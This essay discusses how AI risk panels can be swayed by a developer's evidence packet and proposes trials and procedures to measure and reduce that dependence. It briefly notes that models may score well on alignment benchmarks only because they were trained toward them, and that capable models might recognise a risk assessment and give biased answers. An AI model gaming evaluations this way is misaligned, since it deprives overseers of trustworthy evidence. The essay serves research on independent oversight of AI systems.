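How much a reviewer's agreement should lower a panel's estimate depends on how likely the reviewer would be to agree even if the model were dangerous. Suppose a panel puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and a reviewer endorses the developer's low rating 95% of the time when the model is safe. If the reviewer works mostly from the developer's evidence and would also endorse the rating for 60% of dangerous models, the endorsement should lower the panel's estimate only to 6.6%. With good independent evidence,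 the reviewer might endorse the rating for just 20% of dangerous models, and the estimate should then fall to 2.3%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for METR or any other reviewer, but the example shows why a panel needs to know what the reviewer saw. If the reviewer and the developer relied on the same tests, a panel that treats the rating and the endorsement as two separate reasons for reassurance counts the same evidence twice.

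### Should the evidence itself be public?

In September 2026, several weeks before the November redactions, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, the claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra says that much more concrete evidence is needed first, and that investigators should publish as much of it as they can so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

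Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is hard now because private exchanges between competitors raise social and legal difficulties. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could take part. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and a company could pick the evaluator that goes easiest on it.

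Anthropic argues that some of the relevant information should stay confidential because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It proposes letting evaluators see nearly everything and publish their reasoned conclusions, along with whatever evidence they can share. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

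METR's earlier reviews give this position some support. In October 2025 METR judged that the redactions struck a reasonable balance, and in March 2026 it thought that publishing the five redacted passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It had only minor complaints, such as that Anthropic could safely have published part of one passage.

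In November the redacted evidence was central. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Such information is hard to separate from evidence of danger, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up a company's research also shows rivals how to speed up theirs. Publishing that account could worsen the risk under review and cause Anthropic to lose its lead.

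Cotra accepts that investigators will never be able to publish everything. METR's own report on a security incident at Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code. So the disagreement is largely about who should bear the burden of proof for each omission, and whether a trusted evaluator can adequately replace published evidence. The replacement is weakest on Cotra's third point, because others can't check what METR concludes from its access to Anthropic unless the evidence is published. METR's independence is also a matter of degree, since AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them for its research.

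### What the law requires

Anthropic gave METR most of this access by choice. The company has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but that pledge alone does not determine what the evaluators may see.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must say to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the law as enacted does not require them to use outside evaluators or to show them anything in particular. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those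 concerns allow, describe and explain each redaction.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on access, but companies choose whether to sign it. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They also commit to giving such evaluators access to the models' most capable versions and, where available, those versions' chains of thought. The code allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These commitments mainly concern access to models, and would not have entitled METR to the unredacted reports, staff surveys and internal data that its reviews of Anthropic relied on.

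## What experiments would measure a panel's dependence on its packet?

METR's reviews lacked a comparison team that judged the same evidence without seeing Anthropic's ratings. A randomised trial would provide one, but nobody appears to have published a trial that randomises whether an AI risk panel sees a developer's figure. Economists have run similar trials on other forecasts, and an organiser could borrow most of their methods.

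### The basic trial

In the simplest version, researchers give every panelist the same evidence and randomly assign the rest of each packet. The table shows four packets with invented results.

| Packet | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Evidence only | 1% |
| Evidence and the developer's figure, 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Evidence, the developer's figure and its reasoning | 0.2% |
| Evidence and a different credible figure, 3% | 1.25% |

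Comparing the panelists who saw 0.01% with those who saw 3% measures how much the size of the figure shifts their estimates. Their medians differ by a factor of about 3 and the figures by a factor of 300, which gives an anchoring index of 0.2. Because both groups saw a number, the comparison excludes the effects of seeing any number at all, such as greater certainty. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, recommend such "active" control groups partly for this reason. The organiser still needs the evidence-only group to measure how disclosure changes the panel's estimate. In this example, disclosure lowers it by a factor of 2.5. Comparing panelists who see the figure alone with those who also see its reasoning measures what they learn from the developer's argument. Here, the reasoning halves the estimate again.

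Moving towards the developer's figure counts as bias only if every packet already contains the evidence behind that figure. If the developer reached 0.01% because of a test that the packet leaves out, the figure is the panelists' only sign of that test, so they are right to move towards it. If every packet describes the test, panelists who also see the figure have much less reason to give a lower estimate than those who don't. If they still give lower estimates, the cause is probably anchoring or double counting. The trial can't distinguish those two errors, but an organiser would want to prevent both.

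Developers keep some of their evidence private, so this condition is hard to meet with a real risk report. Experimenters could get around this by asking an independent analyst to read exactly what the panelists will read and state a figure. That figure can't reflect private evidence, but panelists may trust it more or less than they would a developer's figure.

Even then, the figure carries some information, because whoever produced it may be good at interpreting evidence. A fifth group could see the same 0.01% labelled as the output of a random number generator, which would give them no reason to follow it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used this design on language models. Each model saw identical numbers, presented either as random or as coming from a reliable source. Jhang calculated a log-scale anchoring index for each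 presentation and took the difference. The index for random numbers measures anchoring, and the difference measures how much more the model's estimate moves when the source is presented as reliable. With people, the random group would probably understate anchoring, since random numbers tend to pull estimates less than plausible ones do.

### Varying the figure without deceiving anyone

If an organiser invented the second figure, panelists who found out would have little reason to trust the next packet. Roth and Wohlfart (2019), in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, avoided this problem by using two real forecasts. In summer 2017 they asked 1,124 Americans in full-time work how likely the economy was to shrink in the last quarter of the year. They then randomly assigned each person to see one of two forecasts from the same survey of professional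 forecasters, either 35%, from the most pessimistic forecaster, or 5%, from one of the most optimistic. They described the source in the same way for both. People moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the forecast they saw.

To limit anchoring, Roth and Wohlfart spent about ten minutes on other questions before asking for the second estimate. They also surveyed 737 of the participants again two weeks later without repeating the forecasts. The differences in expectations had shrunk but mostly remained. If anchoring fades faster than learning, this suggests that people had learned something. A panel could use the same check, although its published estimate would usually come from the first day.

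Real figures for AI risk are also far enough apart to use in an experiment. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the worried group ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100. An organiser could show panelists either number and truthfully describe it as the median of 11 people who had spent eight weeks on the question. That description would still be selective, because it omits how the collaboration's organisers chose those people, so panelists should see both figures and an explanation once the trial is over.

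A developer's own figure is harder to vary because developers publish their ratings in words rather than numbers. An organiser could already test whether seeing a rating of "low" changes a panel's estimate compared with seeing no rating. Comparing two numbers would require a developer willing to submit one.

Some panelists in the evidence-only group may look up the developer's rating, which would make the groups more alike and cause the trial to understate the effect. The organiser could run the trial before the developer publishes its rating, or call the model "Model A" and remove identifying details. But masking can make estimates less accurate. The AI panels run by Lorenz and Fritz lost most of their accuracy when they didn't know which AI agents they were judging. Experts may also recognise a masked model from its test scores, so the organiser should ask them afterwards which model they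 thought it was.

A trial of this kind can run inside an existing panel. Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Frictions in Forecasting*, registered one for a monthly survey of financial experts in Germany. All participants see their own previous growth forecast and the panel's average. A random subset also learns what share of the other forecasters gave a lower forecast. The information is all true, and both groups state their forecasts before and after seeing it.

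### Who chose the evidence, and in what order

To measure how the choice of documents affects estimates, the organiser would first assemble a pool of true documents about one model, perhaps forty. A developer, a critic and a neutral party would each choose ten for a packet, under the same page limit. The organiser would randomly assign each panelist one packet, and another group would read all forty documents as a benchmark. Each role would need several compilers working separately, because with only one developer and one critic, a gap between their readers' estimates could just mean that one of them was better at choosing documents.

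People who read the developer's packet and people who read the critic's may reasonably give different estimates, because they have read different evidence. To help interpret the gap, the organiser could tell a random half of each group who compiled their packet and how many documents it was chosen from. If these people give the same estimates as the others, they are probably not correcting for selection. Afterwards, everyone could read the remaining documents and estimate again. If the groups still differ after reading the same forty documents, what they read first is still influencing them.

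To measure order effects, the organiser would give panelists the documents in different orders. Four documents have 24 possible orders, but four are enough for a balanced design: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each document appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. If Murray and colleagues had varied the order of their five hacking puzzles, they could have checked whether presenting them in order of rising difficulty raised the experts' estimates. Panelists should be told that the order was assigned at random, so that they don't read anything into it.

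These trials can also be combined. In a two-by-two layout, chance decides separately whether a panelist sees the developer's figure and who compiled the packet. The medians here are invented:

| Packet compiled by | Without the figure | With the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 2% | 1% |
| Developer | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Showing panelists the figure halves their estimate when they have the critic's packet but cuts it to a fifth when they have the developer's. Separate trials of disclosure and curation would miss this interaction, which matters because a real developer may supply both the figure and most of the evidence. The combined layout needs fewer panelists to measure the two separate effects, since every panelist counts towards both. However, detecting the interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a separate effect of the same size.

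### How many panelists a trial needs

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the usual formula for the number of people in each of two groups:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here δ is the shift the trial should be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, both in factors of ten. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ if it exists (80% power), z₂ is 0.84.

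Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the organiser wants to detect a shift of 0.5. That shift is a change by a factor of about 3.2, such as from 1% to 0.32%. Then n = 2 × 1 × 7.85 / 0.25, or 63 people per group.

Most of the spread comes from disagreements that panelists had before they saw the figure. The organiser can adjust for these disagreements by asking each panelist for an estimate after they read the evidence but before they see the figure. This multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between first and final estimates. The number falls from 63 to 23 if ρ = 0.8, and to 48 if ρ = 0.5.

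Discussion raises the number of people needed again, because panelists who talk to each other no longer give independent estimates. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the correction as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the size of the discussion groups and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike people within a group are than people from different groups. With groups of five and an ICC of 0.2, the correction is 1.8, which raises the number from 23 to 41. Rounding up to whole groups gives nine groups, or 45 people, for each version of the packet.

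| Spread of estimates (factors of ten) | Shift to detect | One estimate each | With a first estimate | With a first estimate and discussion in fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 3.2 | 63 | 23 | 41 |
| 1 | Factor of 2 | 174 | 63 | 113 |
| 2 | Factor of 3.2 | 252 | 91 | 163 |

An ICC of 0.2 may be too low. Most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.2, but seminar groups in education aren't trying to agree on a number. The two groups of cybersecurity experts ended 34 percentage points apart on the hardest puzzle. With an ICC of 0.5, the trial would need 68 people per version of the packet.

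The assumed spread of one factor of ten looks reasonable for some questions. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 lay fairly evenly between 0.1% and near certainty, a spread of about 0.9 factors of ten. Their estimates for 2030 ranged over ten factors of ten. If those were also evenly distributed, a trial without first estimates would need more than 500 people per group. An organiser should therefore test the packet on the 2100 question, even if policymakers care more about 2030.

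The choice of figures matters just as much. With an index of 0.2, near the bottom of the range in other professions, the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% would produce a shift of 0.44 orders of magnitude, close to what a trial with 63 people per group can detect. Figures differing by a factor of five would produce a shift of only 0.14, which a trial of that size would usually miss.

Two groups need 126 people in total without first estimates and 46 with them, while four groups need 252 and 92. Past panels could have supported these trials, if everybody had worked alone:

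| Panel | People | Largest of these trials it could support |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts | 339 | Four groups, no first estimate |
| 2025 study of 24 AI risks | 272 | Four groups, no first estimate |
| 2022 tournament | 169 | Four groups, with a first estimate |
| Biosecurity survey | 68 | Two groups, with a first estimate |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | 22 | None |

The trial by Hack and colleagues plans for 60 to 75 people in each group, so the numbers are achievable with professional forecasters. But the table slightly understates how many people are needed. Not every LEAP member answers every survey, and an organiser who makes three comparisons should apply a stricter test to each, which raises the required group sizes from 63 to 84 and from 23 to 31. The formula also compares averages of the log estimates, whereas panels usually publish medians. Comparing medians takes about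 50% more people if the estimates follow a bell curve on the log scale.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 24 AI risks, showed experts their peers' responses between rounds. In a trial that gave panelists different packets, this would spread a figure's influence to people who hadn't seen it, so panelists should see responses only from others with the same packet. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes in their severity definitions could move some risks across their 10% comparison threshold. The same methods could measure this effect by giving each panelist one of two versions of the definitions.

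Collecting first estimates could hide part of the figure's effect, because a panelist who has just written 1% may stay close to it to be consistent. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies that found little such distortion, but neither involved an AI risk panel. A standing panel such as LEAP could instead use answers from an earlier survey. Panelists would be less likely to remember those answers, but the answers would also correlate less with the final estimates.

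### Scoring the effect against known answers

A trial can show that a figure halved a panel's estimate without showing whether the panel became more accurate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that flood-risk modellers can check their predictions against flood records, but that no equivalent records exist for AI catastrophe. An organiser can still add questions whose answers can be checked, and vary the packet for those too.

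Some questions resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked AI models to predict what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do, will be on 10 March 2027. The models' median prediction was 176. A human panel could answer the same question with or without seeing a developer's own prediction. Other questions already have answers that the panel can't see. For example, a developer might have finished a test but not published it, and could give the organiser both the result and the prediction its staff made beforehand.

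Suppose such a test measures how often novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with AI help, and the developer predicted 2%. The evidence-only group estimates 20%, and the group that also saw the prediction estimates 8%. The packet effect is the same whatever the true result is, but whether the prediction made the panel more accurate depends on that result. If the true result is 5%, seeing the prediction cut the panel's error from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.6. If it is 30%, seeing the prediction increased the error from a factor of 1.5 to almost 4.

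The organiser needs many questions, preferably about several developers, to tell whether a developer's figures generally help. On a single question, the developer may just have been lucky. Adding panelists doesn't solve this, since all of them answer the same question about the same result.

On some subjects, a panel that ignored a stated figure would do worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that can run with or without the current market price for each question, and calls that price the most powerful single input on questions that have one. Unlike a developer's figure, a market price combines the views of many people who lose money when they are wrong. But the example shows why an organiser shouldn't treat a small packet effect as a success in itself.

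Results on checkable questions may not carry over to catastrophes. A developer has a reason to be honest if it knows its prediction about a laboratory test will be checked, but much less reason if nobody can score its estimate of a catastrophe. Very small probabilities are also hard to score. If a panel gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, its estimates were probably too high, since there was only a 5% chance of that result if they were right. Few organisers could find 300 suitable questions, and even that many could fail to reveal a tenfold overestimate, because if the true probability were 0.1%, at least one event would still happen about a quarter of the time.

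### Language models as a cheap pilot

A panel of AI models can read fifty versions of a packet in an afternoon, so an organiser could use it to choose which versions to test on people. The most prominent current AI panel is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. It takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch index, with no more than one from each model family, and publishes the median of their forecasts. The first panel consisted of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. The institute bases its case for trusting them on its forecasting benchmark, on which an AI model had matched superforecasters in July.

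AIRO's median for an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The institute also asked the models to assume that AI would progress faster than they expected over the next six months. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This resembles a packet experiment, but the models were responding to an assumption rather than evidence.

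AIRO's ordinary results can't be used to measure the effect of a packet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO runs weekly and each model does its own research on the web. A change from one week to the next could therefore come from new events, different searches or a new model in the panel. For a pilot, the organiser would turn off web search, fix the packet's contents and run the same models on each version of the packet.

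Even without web access, models can draw on published figures from their training data. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published polls. If so, an evidence-only group of models has already been exposed to other people's figures.

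Anyone who used the models' narrow range to plan a human trial would also recruit too few people. The models' answers have a spread of roughly 0.2 on a base-10 log scale, and with that spread the sample-size formula gives three people per group instead of 63.

Many models don't amount to many independent panelists, either. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two, and adding more at the same correlation can never bring the total above two. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a similar effective number to study markets in which ten AI agents trade. Repeated runs of a single model still help somewhat, because its answers vary by chance. Kauk averaged five runs for each model,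 which made the estimates considerably more reliable.

The evidence on whether models anchor as people do is mixed. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cites research in which models reproduced several human biases, though the effects could differ in size from those in people. In the experiment by Jhang, the numbers shown were 1.5 times too high or too low. When the numbers were openly random, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an anchoring index of about 0.95, meaning it nearly copied them. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, and GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed little anchoring. Some of these results are weak evidence about bias, because GPT-6.1-sol and Google's Gemini Flash could already answer many of the questions. No model has a known answer to recall for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a model that ignored random numbers when asked about known facts might still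 follow a developer's figure.

Changing the format also had opposite effects on different models. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. An organiser who pilots this format on one model therefore can't assume the result will hold for another model, let alone for people.

Pilots that score models against known answers should also use questions that resolved after the models' training cutoff, the date after which they have no data, or results that nobody has published. Otherwise, a model may have learned the answer in training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) similarly accounts for the cutoff by comparing each model's forecasts with the market price on that date, because the final price reflects later news.

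Model panels also have a circularity problem when they estimate AI risk. Jackson and colleagues warn that the systems giving the estimates are built in the same way as the systems being assessed. More capable models might recognise a risk assessment and give biased answers. Anthropic and OpenAI made all four models on AIRO's panel, so the circularity would be greater if a panel like that reviewed either company's risk report.

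Pilots are therefore better for finding faults in a packet than for predicting the size of its effect on people. Lorenz and Fritz discovered an ambiguous ransomware question because their AI panelists misread it. An organiser who found such a fault in a pilot could fix the wording before experts saw it.

### What the organisers should publish

Before the trial, the organisers should register a plan that states the groups, the main comparison, the number of panelists and the smallest effect that would matter. The plan should also settle choices that could change the result, such as how to treat answers of 0%, which have no logarithm, and panelists who drop out. Jhang published such a plan before collecting the main data and later listed the departures from it. Of the 45 planned tests, 12 gave significant results, 11 of these remained significant after a check on missing answers, and only one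 effect was clearly larger than the minimum set in advance. Because the plan listed all the tests, readers can see that the other 33 gave no significant result.

Afterwards, the organisers should publish every version of the packet in full, including the exact questions and the order of the pages. If a packet contains confidential evidence, they should at least describe the evidence they left out of the published version and say which groups saw it. For curation trials, they should also publish the pool of documents so that readers can see what each compiler left out.

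Researchers running these experiments should release each person's first and final estimates without names, along with the packet that person received. Individual estimates show changes that a median can hide, such as half the panel moving up while the other half moves down. They also let other researchers use a different scale or treat extreme answers differently. Such data are uncommon. When Lorenz and Fritz looked for studies with individual estimates and written reasons that were recent enough to test their AI panels, they found two in cybersecurity. Saeri and colleagues have made the data from their 272 experts public.

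A trial's main result should be the packet's effect on estimates, expressed as a factor with its uncertainty. With 63 people per group and a spread of one factor of ten, a trial might find that the developer's figure lowered estimates by a factor of 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.1. If it instead found a reduction by a factor of 1.3, the interval would run from a 1.8-fold increase to a 2.8-fold reduction. The organisers could then say that they had detected no effect, but they could not conclude that the panel was independent of its packet.

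## Which ways of handling the packet make a panel less dependent on it?

An organiser can easily limit the influence of a developer's figure by asking panellists for their estimates before showing it to them. Limiting the influence of the developer's choice of evidence is harder, because somebody has to find out what is missing from the packet. Forensic scientists, psychologists and food safety regulators have devised procedures that could help with both problems, but they have tested few of them against known answers.

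### Estimating before the figure appears

A panelist who has seen a developer's figure faces much the same problem as a forensic examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print. Knowing what the suspect's print looks like can affect what the examiner sees in the smudge. Other information about the case can also change the examiner's conclusions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

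A 2008 letter on DNA evidence, *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that examiners analyse and document the crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample. They could revise their analysis afterwards if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a change makes possible bias easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also state how confident they are in each judgment before they see the suspect's sample. They can then revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by another examiner.

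A risk panel could follow similar steps:

1. Panelists read the evidence without the developer's figure or overall rating.
2. Each panelist records an estimate, a confidence level and the main reasons.
3. The organiser reveals the figure, with a list of the evidence behind it that marks what the packet already contained.
4. Panelists may revise their estimates, but must say what they learned from the figure.
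5. The organiser publishes the medians from both rounds.

The list in step 3 would help panelists avoid counting shared evidence twice, though it is not part of the forensic procedure. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes the same error in court. A DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect may lean towards a match. The jury then hears from the eyewitness and the examiner, and counts the eyewitness's account twice.

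The best evidence for having panelists estimate before they read the packet comes from experiments on advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared people who formed a judgment before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. In one experiment, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 1,232 people guessed ages from photographs. Some received bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw bad advice first anchored on it, while those who had already guessed resisted it better. Guessing first also gave more accurate answers when the advice was good, because people who saw good advice first tended to move away from it.

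Estimating first has a drawback, because people who already have an opinion tend to give other people's too little weight. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group gave their own estimates, saw five other people's, and could then revise. They left their estimates unchanged 52.5% of the time, and their final answers were wrong by 76 calories on average. Another group, who saw six people's estimates without knowing what the food was, were wrong by 66. In a second experiment, students who knew the food did no better when they weren't asked for a first estimate. Skipping the first round would therefore probably not make panelists with settled views more open to a developer's figure.

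The organiser must also decide the order of the remaining evidence. An expanded version of linear sequential unmasking starts with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias the reader. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) gives laboratories a worksheet for applying it. People can disagree about which order those criteria imply. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview in a fictional abuse case. About a third would read the transcript first, then watch the recording and then read the suspect's statement. Nearly as many would start with the recording. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's emotions would bias them.

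### Withholding the figure altogether

An organiser could instead never show panelists the figure and publish it beside their estimate, which keeps the two opinions separate. *Including anchors when seeking advice* (Larrick, 2026) reports that adding a second opinion improves accuracy more than adding any later one, and that opinions help most when they are independent. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found, in five studies with 6,981 participants, that averaging the two opinions helped less when people mentioned their own number while asking for advice, as in "Do you think eight weeks is enough?", because the adviser's answer then shared some of the asker's error.

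The main objection is that the figure may be informative. In the experiments by Rader and colleagues, people who received advice in either order did better than people who received none. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, some forensic scientists similarly argue that context makes examiners more accurate. Dror would hide irrelevant information, such as a suspect's criminal record, but not highly relevant information that causes little bias. A figure from staff who have read thousands of transcripts is relevant, but it may also bias the panel heavily.

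The more accurate the developer, the more a panel loses by ignoring its figure. A panel that is typically off by one order of magnitude loses little by ignoring a developer whose errors are twice as large. But if the developer is typically off by only half an order of magnitude, and its errors are unrelated to the panel's, giving its figure the best weight would reduce the panel's typical error from 1 order of magnitude to 0.45.

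The organiser can recover most of this loss by withholding the figure from panelists and combining it with their median afterwards, using a weight chosen in advance. In the calorie experiment, a simple average of each student's first estimate and the five others was off by 55 calories, compared with 76 when the students combined the numbers themselves. A formula also prevents the panel from moving too far as a result of every panelist adjusting separately. But a formula needs a number, and developers currently describe the risk in words. The organiser would also have to defend the weight, so it makes sense to publish the panel's estimate, the developer's figure and the combination separately.

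Withholding a developer's risk rating from the packet works poorly when the rating is already public. Many AI experts will know before they open the packet that Anthropic rated a risk "low."

### Numbers in the questions

A packet without the developer's figure can still contain anchors. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) reports asking roughly 180 people on his training courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and for the probability that they had more than 2 million. People who answered the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both.

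The Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan helped develop, avoids suggesting numbers to experts. They first write down the lowest and highest values they find plausible, then a value that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Their own limits may still act as anchors, but they pull the estimate in opposite directions.

The More-Or-Less Elicitation tool takes the opposite approach and shows people many numbers. Clausen and Welsh (2018), in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, tested it on 62 people who predicted scores in Australian football matches. Before each prediction, participants said whether a team would score more or less than a stated number between 20 and 300. For half of the predictions, they then gave an estimate directly. For the other half, the tool showed them ten pairs of random numbers between 0 and 300, and they used a slider to mark which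 number in each pair they thought was closer to the true score and how sure they were. If someone was 90% confident that the score was closer to 100 than to 200, the estimate for that pair was 110. The tool then averaged the ten estimates.

The correlation between the number participants had seen beforehand and their estimate was 0.27 when they answered directly and 0.02 when they used the tool. But estimates made with the tool were off by 46 points on average, compared with 40 for direct answers. Clausen and Welsh attribute this to the wide range of possible answers. Someone who never moved the slider would end up near 150, the middle of the range, which is well above a typical score.

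The same flaw would matter more for small risks. If a version of the tool drew probabilities from 0.0001% to 100% on a log scale, a panelist with no opinion would end up near 0.1%. If the range started at 0.01%, the same panelist would end up near 1%. The organiser might therefore add a new anchor while removing the old one. The tool also takes time, since a survey of six questions would need 60 comparisons.

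### What remains after the figure is gone

A panel that never sees the developer's figure still relies on the developer's choice of tests. In the earlier example, a developer runs ten tests and the packet has room for five, all clean. The panel initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. Suppose the developer's figure is 0.1%, that it adds no information to the five results, and that seeing it moves panelists' estimates 35% of the way towards it on a log scale.

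| What panelists know | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Five clean results and the developer's figure | 0.3% |
| Five clean results only | 0.6% |
| Five clean results, chosen from ten tests | 6.5% |

Withholding the developer's figure removes the anchoring completely, but only doubles the estimate. Telling panelists how the developer selected the results raises the estimate another elevenfold. An organiser who had hidden the figure might therefore think the panel was independent when its estimate was still far too low.

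### An opposing brief

A critic can write a brief for the same packet, responding to the developer's choice of evidence. The organiser would give the critic the developer's evidence, an equal page limit and enough time, and let the developer correct factual errors. The most useful sentence in the brief may be a plain statement such as "the developer ran ten tests and reported five."

Some evidence suggests that opposing material helps. Clausen and Welsh cite earlier studies in which people anchored less when they considered contradictory information, and students in Brenner's study were less biased when prompted to think about the missing side. Dror recommends that investigators compare several explanations of the same evidence, and cites research in which doing so led to different, though not necessarily more accurate, conclusions.

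A knowledgeable critic may also catch wrong numbers. When Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities for a risk model, they secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert in one field, and spotting a false number is easier than noticing that a result is missing. A critic who sees only the packet could miss the same omissions as the panel.

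The organiser has to pay the critic and choose one who will do the job well. Because a weak case for one side can strengthen belief in the other, a poor brief could be worse than none. Critics also select evidence, so both briefs can leave out a result that suits neither writer.

### Evidence files from neutral staff

SHELF gives panelists an evidence dossier, a single document that brings together the most relevant evidence. As O'Hagan describes it, the client who wants the estimate does some initial research for a first draft. The experts read the draft and add anything it lacks, so that all of them have the same final version. They review it together, give private estimates, and refer to it when they explain their disagreements. The dossier is meant to stop people relying too heavily on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily, which is often recent work or their own.

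The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommends a version of SHELF as one of three methods. Its 2014 *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* starts the elicitation process with problem definition and preparatory work, well before anyone gives an estimate. Writing a dossier evidently takes some skill, since Sahlin (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports that two of the twelve courses in an EFSA training programme covered only that.

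An AI risk panel would need to change how SHELF produces the first draft of the packet. If the developer is the client, that draft would contain the evidence the developer selected, and panelists could add only evidence they already knew about. Neutral staff should write the draft instead and include a list of every test the developer ran, whether or not it shared the result.

No experiment shows how much a dossier improves estimates. O'Hagan says it isn't possible to tell which of the leading elicitation methods is most accurate, because a fair comparison would need many randomly assigned experts and many questions.

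The work takes time. At a 2014 SHELF workshop on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over, five experts spent the morning on training, practice and the dossier, and didn't begin the estimate that O'Hagan describes until 14:15. Murray and colleagues found that experts needed up to a month of part-time work to complete one AI risk model. Sending experts a good document also doesn't guarantee that they will absorb it. When EFSA first tried a remote method, it emailed detailed instructions to the experts, whose answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

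### Letting panelists ask for more

Panelists could also request documents and tests themselves. They would read the packet, submit questions, and receive the answers before recording an estimate. The organiser should send all panelists every answer and a list of the requests the developer refused, so they can take the refusals into account.

Asking the developer whether it ran a test can help even if it won't share the result. In the earlier example of a missing test result, silence raises the panel's estimate only from 10% to 13% when the developer is as likely as not to have run the test. If the developer truthfully says it didn't, the estimate should return to 10%. If it admits it did but withholds the result, and has no innocent reason for doing so, the estimate should rise to 36%.

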